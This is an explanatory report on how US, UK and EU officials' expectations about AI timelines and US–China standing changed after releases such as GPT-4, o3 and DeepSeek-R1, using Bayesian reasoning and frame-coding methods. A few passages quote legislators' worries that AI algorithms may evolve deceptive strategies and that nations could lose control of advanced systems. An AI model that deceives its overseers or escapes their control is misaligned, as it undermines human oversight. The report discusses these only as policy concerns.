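# How GPT-4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 changed what governments expected of AI

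## What governments expected of AI when ChatGPT appeared

Official expectations of artificial intelligence (AI) are the statements that government bodies and office-holders make, on the record or in planning documents, about what AI will be able to do and when. By 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the US and British governments had published long strategies and forecasts on AI, but had written much less about when machines might match people in all areas. Over the next three and a half years, AI developers announced results that surprised many people in and around government, including the exam scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, its model o3 in late 2024 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 a month later. These results could change different beliefs. An official who decides that AI is advancing faster than expected may want different policies from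 one who decides that China has nearly caught up with the United States.

### Terms

All of these results came from large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, describes the process in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). A model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks; "unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believe" and "able". During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to improve its predictions. When a user asks a question, the model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

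Most developers of frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, keep those parameters private. Customers use these closed models through a website or a paid connection. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. The USCC uses "open-source" for models whose developers also release the code and the training data. For governments, the practical difference is large because a developer can shut off access to a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open-weight one.

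Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored by the share the model gets right. A high score may not carry over to ordinary use, and the USCC warns that benchmarks often overstate what a model can do, especially when the test is narrow, flawed or easy to game. There is also no single international standard for benchmarks.

A percentile ranks one test-taker against the others. If 1,000 people sit an exam and 900 of them score below a candidate, that candidate is at the 90th percentile. The same answers earn a higher percentile in a weaker group.

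Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Most people use the term roughly as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does in its briefing *AGI*, to mean a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A 1997 definition, from a discussion of international security, required systems that could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets the bar at most economically valuable work. The USCC set it higher still in its November 2024 annual report, which said AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as quoted by MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The report's first recommendation to Congress was an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A forecast date for AGI means little without a definition, because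 a system that did most office work as well as an average employee would satisfy some of these definitions and fall far short of others.

### Officials and the texts they leave

Presidents and ministers leave speeches, forewords, orders and strategies. These show what they were willing to say in public, though staff will often have written the words. Legislators leave bills, hearing transcripts and committee reports, and they also create advisory bodies, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The *Preface* to the NSCAI's final report of March 2021 describes its 15 commissioners as technologists, business executives, academic leaders and national security professionals nominated by Congress and the executive branch. The commissioners reached consensus on the report and supplied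 draft laws and executive orders with it. Its conclusions therefore carry more weight than one member's opinion, but they are advice and not government policy.

Forecasts that give reasons would most likely come from economic and scientific advisers, such as the White House Council of Economic Advisers and the UK's Government Office for Science. Intelligence bodies publish threat assessments and long-range studies but keep most of their writing secret. Government AI institutes, which test new models and publish some of the results, have existed only since November 2023, when Britain set up the first. No government had one when ChatGPT appeared, and officials relied on outside experts, developers and occasional large reviews.

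Three such reviews from 2021 give a fair picture of what governments expected of AI before ChatGPT. The NSCAI published its final report in March. In the same month, the National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence community, published *Global Trends 2040*. The British government published its ten-year AI strategy in September.

The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* says the Council has published the series every four years since 1997 to help US policymakers early in each administration. It also says the Council does not aim to make a specific prediction of the world in 2040. Value Match's *CIA Global Trends A More Contested World 2040* reproduces a disclaimer that the study does not represent the coordinated view of the intelligence community or US policy. The forecast is evidence of what a group of government analysts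 thought worth preparing for.

### AGI in the documents of 2021

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* gives no date for the arrival of AGI, which its technology chapter defines as a future system that may match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity. A chart in the chapter runs from 1970 to 2060. Its lower part shows examples of narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one specific task, such as antilock brakes, spam filters, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. Above them is a region for general intelligence, labeled "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

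British officials were wary of such forecasts. In the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), they recalled that since the 1950s excitement about AI had repeatedly given way to "AI winters", as the promised breakthroughs stayed "about 20 years away". They conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction, but took a "firm stance" that government should watch the technology's evolution and take the possibility of AGI seriously. They also noted that concern about the safety of such systems was not confined to the fringes of the field. They gave no date in their discussion of the longer term, but argued against waiting for one because AI could disrupt society, as the car and the internet had done, long before any system "wakes up".

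The plainest statement about timing appears in a draft report that the NSCAI circulated in January 2021, which described breakthroughs towards more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The draft still urged the United States to keep studying and working towards systems with more human-like capabilities, which it said would have enormous economic, social and security effects. The draft is not evidence of what the 15 commissioners finally agreed, but it shows that "decades" was a respectable estimate in a document of this kind two months before publication. The final report's chapter on the state of the technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, described existing systems as narrow and deep, and fundamentally different in their abilities from people.

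Officials' expectations were close to those of AI researchers at the time. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that the median estimate among AI researchers in the 2010s placed AGI in the second half of this century. According to Slator, a translation-industry trade publication, an earlier US government report had pointed to a long history of excessive optimism about AI and put the arrival of AGI anywhere "from 2030 to centuries from now". That range is so wide that hardly any result could contradict it.

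The vagueness of these passages makes it hard to support a later claim that governments "shortened their timelines", because only the NSCAI's draft contains something like a timeline to shorten. The British remark about 20 years is a complaint about forecasters, not a forecast that AGI was at least 20 years off. The Council's "unclear" is compatible with either an early or a late arrival.

### What officials did expect, and by when

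The same documents make more confident predictions about AI short of AGI. The National Intelligence Council expected AI applications to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, through improvements such as better healthcare, safer transport, personalised education and higher crop yields. It expected AI to transform almost all industries, with people and machines commonly working in teams. It observed that the time needed to develop and deploy a new technology was shrinking from decades to years, sometimes less. The chapter's section on AI covers manipulated video and military systems but does not mention programs that write.

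At least one official body, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), had noted surprising progress in language models before ChatGPT appeared. Its commissioners wrote that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult" and that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". Their footnote cites OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Some 20 months before ChatGPT, the commissioners saw "no AI slowdown in sight", but they did not conclude from the progress in language that machines would gain general abilities. They noted in their January draft that even the best systems lacked common-sense reasoning, and in the final report they expected the next decade of research to go largely into making AI more robust, more general and more trustworthy.

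The UK Government based its planning on three stated assumptions about the 2020s: progress in AI would depend on access to people, data, computing power and finance; AI would become mainstream in much of the economy; and regulation would have to keep up. None of these assumptions covered when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as passing a bar exam. The government also compared AI to James Watt's steam engine, a technology with many uses whose effects spread through the whole economy.

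When the Americans named years, they were usually writing about readiness or rivalry. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* of the NSCAI, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work wrote that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025. They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, and judged China already a peer in many areas and ahead in some applications. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment. The National Intelligence Council thought competition for talent, knowledge and markets might produce new technological leaders in the 2030s. Before ChatGPT, then, Washington had much more definite expectations about which country would lead than about what the leading AI systems would be able to do. These documents had also prepared it for the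 later arrival of a strong Chinese model.

Officials also considered extreme outcomes. The National Intelligence Council listed "runaway AI" beside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as existential risks, meaning threats that could damage life on a global scale. It classed them as low-probability, high-impact events that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. In 2021, the UK Government promised to set up, within about six months, functions to scan for medium- and long-term AI safety issues. Its Office for AI was to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term risks, and the government acknowledged that it needed "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI".

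### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT was less of a technical break than its reception suggested. OpenAI took a model descended from GPT-3 and trained it further with human feedback, using people's judgements of its answers to make it produce more of the kind they preferred. The company then released the chatbot on a free website. Five days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had passed a million users.

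Before that week, a minister who wanted to know what a language model could do had to rely on a briefing or a footnote like the NSCAI's. Afterwards, ministers, journalists and constituents could try one themselves. Each later model had a large audience from the start, and officials had to answer questions about it in public. AGI also became more prominent in official discussion. In a later paper on frontier AI, the UK Government wrote that debate "has intensified" on whether or when AGI might arrive, and offered five plausible scenarios for AI in 2030. But it gave no date for AGI, and cautioned that a model could be disruptive or dangerous without being AGI.

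Governments might have seen the five releases and announcements that followed as new evidence about how fast AI was advancing, how the United States and China compared, or how dangerous the technology was. Three of the models (o1, o3 and R1) are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4 and published its results on exams written for people.
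- September 2024: OpenAI released a first version of o1, its first reasoning model.
- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, before making it available to the public.
- 20 January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model.
- April 2026: the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

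## When a new result changes an official expectation

Each of these five releases was a capability event, the publication of a new AI result or model, whether or not it surprised anyone. A capability shock is a capability event that a given group of officials had thought unlikely by that date, so the same release can shock a parliamentary committee but be expected by the staff of a government AI institute. Showing that a shock took place requires evidence of what those officials expected beforehand. The documents of 2021 contain little such evidence, and an official's later memory of being surprised is weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

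An official expectation is a prediction and can turn out wrong. A planning assumption is a future situation that a government budgets, legislates or prepares for, whether or not the government predicts it. For example, a city can build walls to withstand a once-in-a-century flood without expecting that flood next year.

Accounts of what a government "believes" about AI often fail to distinguish between officials' private views, official assessments, planning assumptions and claims made for effect in speeches. All four can differ without anyone being confused. Suppose a minister privately thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will do most office work by 2030. The ministry's analysts, who have to agree on a wording and defend it, call this "unlikely" in their assessment. The finance department sets aside money for retraining anyway, because the consequences of being unprepared would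 be serious. The minister then tells voters that the change is coming by 2030, because the retraining bill needs their support. Someone who heard only the speech would badly overestimate the minister's confidence, while a reader of the assessment alone might not realize that the government was preparing for the change.

### Surprise and Bayes' rule

How far a result should change an official's mind depends on what the official believed before seeing it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change, and it is simplest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

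odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

An official might think there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and an 80% chance that it is slow. A developer then announces a high score on a hard test. The official judges that such a score had a 60% chance of appearing by now if progress is fast, and a 10% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, so the odds of fast progress rise from 1:4 to 6:4, and the official now thinks there is a 60% chance that progress is fast.

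Now suppose the test is doubtful, because some of the questions may have been in the model's training data or there may be a trick to answering them. A high score would then be fairly likely even if progress were slow, say with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the official's belief rises only to about 27%. The official learns much less from the same score when a slowly improving technology could also have produced it.

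The same calculation for a more sceptical colleague and a more convinced one gives these figures:

| Belief in fast progress beforehand | Chance given beforehand to a high score on the sound test | Belief after the sound test | Belief after the doubtful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 24% | 7% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| 60% | 40% | 90% | 69% |

The sceptic has the most reason to be surprised but moves by only 19 percentage points, while the official who began at 20% moves by 40. A surprising result can therefore change an expectation only a little. A result that was equally unlikely under fast and slow progress can surprise everyone and leave the odds unchanged. A series of mildly surprising results can also change an expectation a lot, because each one multiplies the odds again if it adds new evidence. Two high scores by the same model on similar tests may count for little more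 than one.

### Von der Leyen's "some" and "we"

In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the executive of the European Union, or EU), became one of the few leaders to publicly give both an old and a new expected date for advanced AI.

She began more cautiously, reporting other people's forecast without adopting it. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), given in Paris on 11 February, she said that three new generations of ever more powerful models had come out in just over a year, and added, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." She then argued that the AI race was "far from over" and announced €50 billion to add to the €150 billion that investors and industry had pledged for AI in Europe.

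On 20 May, von der Leyen adopted the forecast in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year." She did not say who had held the earlier view, what "human reasoning" meant or how anyone would recognise that AI was approaching it.

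The expected date hardly moved between the two speeches. "Within a year's time" in Paris meant by February 2026, and "next year" in May meant some time in 2026. But who held the expectation did change. The long jump, from 2050 to 2026, is measured from 2019 and 2020, when the EU designed the budget.

The purpose of the May speech also matters, because von der Leyen was arguing for a budget with more room for the unexpected. She said the EU had committed 90% of the current budget from the start and that its flexible instruments came to less than 4%. AI was her first example of why this was too rigid, followed by floods and heatwaves. A forecast that had shrunk from about 30 years to one supported her argument very well. Right after giving it, she said it was "simply impossible" to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle. That fits a case for flexibility, but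 it seems hard to reconcile with a forecast for the next year.

Between the speeches, on 9 April, the European Commission set out a similar expectation in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). It expected the next generation of frontier models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", a passage quoted in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, two critics of the Commission's AI policy. The word "towards" gives a direction but no date. As a basis for spending on computing power, the statement is a planning assumption, and a much weaker claim than the one von der Leyen made six weeks later.

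### Where the forecast came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the May statement. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited the scientific literature and its own departments' professional knowledge, and named four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montréal. Press accounts of the answer mention no formal assessment.

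The list may not show what the speechwriters had in mind in May. On 14 November the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used generative AI in public documents without saying so. The complaint concerned this answer, and L'Indipendente reports that the material included a link to an address associated with ChatGPT. If staff looked for sources only after the request arrived, the list shows what they thought could justify the sentence, which may not be what prompted it.

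On 10 November, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within a week, more than 200 people had signed. CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* notes that the signatories came from psychology, sociology and ethics as well as computer science. In their open letter, reproduced in part in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate". They traced it to Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose predictions they described as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also worried that Commission staff, who as regulators have to judge what AI companies say about their products, would find this harder once the president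 had repeated the companies' claims.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the scientists were saying that the likelihood ratio of such forecasts is close to 1. An executive who needs investors will predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming, so the prediction is poor evidence that it is. The argument is strong but limited, because executives see their companies' models before the public does, and some of their confidence may come from what they have seen. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much, and US officials face the same difficulty when the companies brief them. The argument also does not apply to Bengio, who is not mentioned in the letter's passage on sources. Progress in 2026 could bear out the forecast, but that would not make an executive's prediction any better as evidence in May 2025.

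A Commission spokesperson said that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said the claim was that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". The spokesperson thus recast a forecast as a planning assumption. That fits the argument of the budget speech but not its words, since "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction by any ordinary reading. The Commission might instead have answered that "approach" is weaker than "reach", and that the President never promised human-level AI in the speech.

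A reader of the LessWrong post *President of European Commission expects human level AI* had suggested a similar but milder explanation, that von der Leyen was moving towards earlier dates in general because experts were, and was not trying to make her own prediction. This is probably the best reading, because it explains how she could go from "some" to "we" in three months without citing anything new.

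### Was there a capability event behind it?

Von der Leyen named no model or test score in either speech. She came closest in Paris, when she mentioned three new generations of models. Press accounts of the Commission's disclosure mention people and their statements, but no particular result.

The one-year forecast was already in the Paris speech, so nothing that happened between February and May can explain it. OpenAI had announced o3 less than eight weeks before that speech, and DeepSeek had released R1 three weeks before it, so either could have played a part. So could ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1, which all came out after the EU had settled its budget. The dates alone are not enough to establish which of these, if any, influenced the forecast.

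A result could also have influenced von der Leyen indirectly. For example, a company might get a striking score, its chief executive might then move a public forecast to an earlier date, and an official might repeat that forecast without having seen the score. The score would then have helped cause the official's expectation, even though the official never mentioned it. But the executive might have made the same forecast without the score, and the speeches would be the same in either case, so they can't show whether the score had any influence.

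In 2026, von der Leyen continued to comment on the pace of AI, but in less exact terms. ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that in June, after a G7 meeting with AI executives, she wrote that AI was developing exponentially. In September, she opened her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026) by calling the speed of change "incredible". According to Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (2026), she also used the speech to call on Europe to "pace the frontier" and to announce plans to bring the leading American AI companies together to discuss the risks. Calling the speed of change "incredible" is still an official statement about pace, but it gives no date or level of ability, so no later event can contradict it.

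### How policymakers respond to evidence in experiments

Economists have tested whether officials update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Their experiments use studies of social programmes rather than AI results, so they can suggest how officials might interpret a new benchmark score but not how any official actually did.

The most detailed test is Vivalt and Coville's *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). They surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video. About 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

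Each respondent considered an imaginary programme of cash payments or school meals in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school, and assigned probabilities to its possible effects on enrolment. Vivalt and Coville then showed them two invented study results, including one that was two percentage points above or below the respondent's own average guess, and so better or worse than they had expected. Some respondents also saw confidence intervals, which indicate how precise an estimate is, and these were randomly chosen to be narrow or wide. Everyone then gave their probabilities again.

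The change can be written as:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Here k is the weight a person puts on the new evidence. Someone who started at 3 points, saw a result of 5 and moved to 4 has a k of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, k should be higher the less sure the person was to begin with and the more precise the study is.

Respondents put more weight on good news than on bad. In the version of the analysis that allowed for error in the answers, k was about 0.17 higher after good news. Respondents also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test. The answers were noisy, and only 55% of the values of k fell between 0 and 1, where a sensible answer should normally lie.

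To estimate the combined effect of such biases, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical respondent reading six studies. The simulated respondent ended up expecting an effect of 4.5 percentage points, about 9% more than the 4.1 expected by someone who followed Bayes' rule. The range that the respondent was 95% sure contained the true effect was 31% too narrow.

In the experiment, policymakers showed no more bias than researchers. But they started out expecting larger effects and were more confident in those expectations, although they knew the programmes less well. This suggests that when an official and a scientist disagree about what a result means, it is probably because they held different beliefs beforehand, not because one is more biased.

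The finding that people neglect precision applies most easily to AI. This neglect resembles treating the doubtful test in the earlier example like the sound one, and moving to 60% when the right figure was 27%. The preference for good news is harder to apply, because the same high score may please a minister for industry and alarm a minister for security.

Other experiments suggest that officials notice the quality of evidence when it comes in a form they can use. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors would pay to learn the results of studies, changed their beliefs on hearing them and valued larger studies more. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in American states and districts also preferred larger studies, but did not favour experiments over observational studies, which are usually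 weaker evidence of cause and effect. Vivalt and Coville's respondents likewise updated their beliefs more in line with Bayes' rule when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval. However, the doubts about an AI benchmark are mostly about its design, and spotting design flaws takes more expertise than comparing sample sizes.

Officials also give great weight to people they trust. In a later experiment, reported in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Most programmes have a total effect smaller than that. The advisers in the experiment knew the place in question and had nothing to sell, which was not true of three of the four people on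 the Commission's list.

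## Telling beliefs about pace from beliefs about US–China standing

In her budget speech, Ursula von der Leyen gave two dates for when AI would reach the same level of ability and mentioned no rival country, so her statement was about pace. American officials' statements are usually harder to interpret because they tend to discuss the pace of AI development and China's progress together, often in one sentence. A phrase like "the race is speeding up" could refer to either.

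### Pace and standing

Take a fixed level of ability, such as completing a particular set of programming tasks, and call it X. A pace belief is a belief about when the best model anywhere will reach X, or about how fast the best models are improving. A standing belief is a belief about which country is ahead and by how much. For the United States and China, the distance can be expressed as a lag:

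lag = date when China reaches X − date when the United States reaches X

Suppose officials expect an American model to reach X in January 2030 and a Chinese model to follow 18 months later. Different kinds of news would change their expectations as follows:

| News | US reaches X | China reaches X | Best model anywhere reaches X | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | January 2030 | July 2031 | January 2030 | 18 months |
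| Both countries are two years further along | January 2028 | July 2029 | January 2028 | 18 months |
| China is closer behind | January 2030 | April 2030 | January 2030 | 3 months |
| Both of these at once | January 2028 | April 2028 | January 2028 | 3 months |
| China is ahead | January 2030 | July 2029 | July 2029 | −6 months |

Moving both dates two years earlier changes only the belief about pace, while cutting the lag to three months and keeping the American date fixed changes only the belief about standing. An official could be alarmed by the smaller lag and still expect the world's most capable AI to arrive on the same date as before. But a large enough change in standing also changes pace. In the last row, China overtakes the US, so its date becomes the date for the best model anywhere, which changes the expected pace by six months.

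Officials may expect an AI milestone sooner because they learn that AI is already more capable than they thought, or because they learn that it is improving faster. Suppose the best model scores 40 on a test, scores rise by 10 points a year, and the milestone is a score of 100, which is six years away. If officials learn that the best model already scores 60, the milestone is four years away. It is also four years away if they learn instead that scores are rising by 15 points a year. But the two discoveries have different effects on more distant milestones. A score of 160, originally 12 years away, is 10 years away with the higher starting score and eight years away with the faster rise. An official who says that AI is "further along than we thought" might mean either that it is more capable or that it is improving faster.

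Two analysts could also look at the same scores and disagree about whether China was catching up, because one measured the gap in points and the other in months. If scores rise by 10 points a year, a country 18 months behind trails by 15 points. If both countries then improve twice as fast and the lag stays at 18 months, the gap in scores doubles to 30 points. If the gap instead stays at 15 points, the lag halves to nine months.

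### Spread and danger

A spread belief concerns how soon, and how cheaply, others can match the best models. Officials might expect a medium-sized company anywhere to match X four years after the leader, then learn that it would need only one year and a tenth of the money. Their expected dates for the United States and China need not change. Beliefs about spread and standing are easy to confuse when the follower is Chinese, and an open-weight release from China, such as R1, can change both.

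A danger belief concerns how much harm current or coming AI could do. It can change without any new model. For example, it can grow if testers find that a system already on sale can break into hospital networks, or weaken if someone finds a good defence. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey of congressional statements posted in January 2026, quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, on how his view had changed over five years: "I've become much more worried than I previously was." Without giving any dates, he explained that many of the strategies that evolve in living organisms are deceptive, and that he saw an analogy with the evolution of AI algorithms.

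Beliefs about AI's dangers can involve foreign countries without being about who is ahead. At a congressional hearing covered in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems, and whether the same could happen to any nation, "including our own". She named the countries as places where an accident might start. Her colleague Dusty Johnson said the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, which suggests that their beliefs about danger changed, though because of testimony rather than a new model.

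The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, sorted the challenges raised at a hearing into commercial and military competition with China, the risk that any nation loses control of superintelligence, and mass unemployment. The first is about US–China standing, and the other two are mostly about danger. All three become more urgent if AI improves quickly, but none is a claim about pace.

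### A test for reading official passages

Four questions help to sort a passage from a speech, report or hearing:

1. Does the claim still make sense with the names of countries struck out?
2. Does the official imply an earlier date or a faster rate of progress?
3. Does the official report a change of view?
4. Does the proposed remedy fit speed (preparation, testing) or rivalry (chip controls, investment)?

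One passage can express several beliefs, so a reader should check for each one separately. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden warned that AI could "spawn new threats" without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. He expressed a belief about danger and a concern about US–China standing, neither of which depended on when anything would happen.

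Many statements about a race contain no claim about pace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects several, including Senator Ted Cruz's "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Senator Maria Cantwell's "we want to win against China". Without the country names, these express only a wish to win. A senator's floor speech published by GovInfo described four companies' spending of some $670 billion on data centres in one year as part of "the most rapid societal transformation in human history". That claim makes sense without reference to any country, but it is only loosely about pace, because society can change quickly while AI models improve at a steady rate.

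Representative Rick Crawford's statement that "the global AI race against China is moving much faster than many think" is harder to classify. Without "against China", it still makes sense and implies a faster pace than many people assume. But Crawford could have meant either that the best models were improving quickly or that China was closing in, and he did not say that he was surprised himself. The safest choice is to code the statement as a claim about US–China standing, and possibly also about pace.

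Some officials ask about pace without expressing a belief. In 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer called for an assessment of "the likelihood of AGI development" and the size of the risks, followed by a policy based on the results. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the passage as a sign of growing interest in AGI among policymakers. It is good evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how soon the senators expected AGI, because people with very different timelines could have supported the same assessment.

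The question about remedies is the least reliable of the four, so a remedy can support a reading based on a government's words but should not overrule those words. A government might fund data centres to beat China or to grow its economy. Governments also act against their own rhetoric. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the repeated loosening of American chip controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

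### Checking the test with two coders

A single reader can easily find whatever they are looking for. The usual safeguard is to have two people code the same passages without consulting each other, and then to compare their answers. The share of passages on which they agree overstates the reliability of the test, since two people who guessed at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

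kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 200 passages and each marks 100 of them as containing a pace claim. They agree on 170, or 85%. If each had picked 100 passages at random, both would have said yes to a quarter of the passages and both no to another quarter, on average, for 50% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved, which here is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Most researchers would accept that as substantial agreement.

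The same 85% agreement can be nearly worthless when pace claims are rare, as they probably are in official texts. If each coder marks only 20 of the 200 passages as containing a pace claim, chance alone produces 82% agreement, and kappa falls to about 0.17. Only five passages are marked by both coders, and most of the 85% comes from passages that obviously contain no pace claim. Reports of agreement on a test like this should therefore include how often each answer occurred.

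A high kappa means that two coders apply a rule in the same way, but the rule may still fail to capture what officials believe, and both coders could misread Crawford in the same direction.

### What studies of AI language have found

Researchers have counted race language in AI texts for several years, much of it in the press. *Mainframes*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. It sorted uses of the frame by whether they explained the world, motivated a change or criticised the frame itself. The number of articles with the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. In the United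 States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

Under the rules in *RheFrameDetect* (2021), a program for finding such frames automatically, a sentence about the Chinese company iFlytek beating Facebook, DeepMind and IBM's Watson in speech-processing competitions counts, for example, but "trade war" does not because it is not about AI. A coder following these rules would learn that a writer saw a contest, but not how fast the writer thought AI was advancing.

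*Contending Frames*, a larger study from CSET, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, but more than 95% of the articles used none of the four, so articles about an arms race are a poor guide to how people usually write about AI.

Some studies do include officials' words. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from political leaders, civil servants, companies, campaigners and others in the EU, the UK and the United States. The four dominant frames were what Stone calls Journey-Race, Journey, War and Building. Industry speakers used Journey-Race very consistently, while academics and advocates switched between many frames. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is closer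 to a study of beliefs about AI's dangers. It codes 44 American and Chinese government and company documents for the risks they mention and the approaches to governance they propose. The government documents are all official and national in scope, so local officials' statements are not mistaken for national policy.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where ten of the 16 participants represented industry. Industry testimony centered on broad, unspecified claims about what AI might do in future, and senators took up these claims and largely accepted the promised benefits. Vague promises can affect beliefs about pace by making a technology sound close without committing anyone to a date. Officials could therefore have come to expect more of AI because of such testimony, even without a new result.

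*What Washington Says About AGI* comes closest to separating the two kinds of belief. For this survey, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for public statements by every member of Congress. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how concerned they were about a threat to humanity, and how far rivalry with China drove their views, from 0 (China did not feature) to 100 (China was the only motive). The survey found about 20 members who took AGI seriously, while China featured in the views of most members who spoke about AI. Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members.

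These numbers are rough. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes its scores as noisy and reports spot checks but no measure of agreement between coders. Its AGI label also covers much more than beliefs about pace. Representative Eric Burlison qualified by saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technology transformations, which someone who thought AGI was impossible could also have said. Only two of the members quoted as taking AGI seriously gave any timeframe for a future advance: Brad Sherman expected intelligence greater than ours "in our lifetime", and Ted Lieu expected AI to become like a supersonic jet engine "in a few years". The survey is therefore decent evidence that Congress talks about China far more than about AGI, but weak evidence of when its members expect AGI.

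### The White House economists' paper of January 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the President's Council of Economic Advisers, discusses both pace and standing. The Council wrote that the "incredible speed of change cannot be overstated" and that many measures of AI were "doubling every few months". From this it concluded that future AI would probably be very different from today's. It also compared countries on investment, performance and adoption, and generally found the United States first, China second and the EU third.

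The speed claim survives without any country names, and it is a claim about a rate. But the measures behind it are a mixture:

| Measure | Growth the Council reports | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | about fourfold a year | 6 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | threefold a year | about 7½ months |
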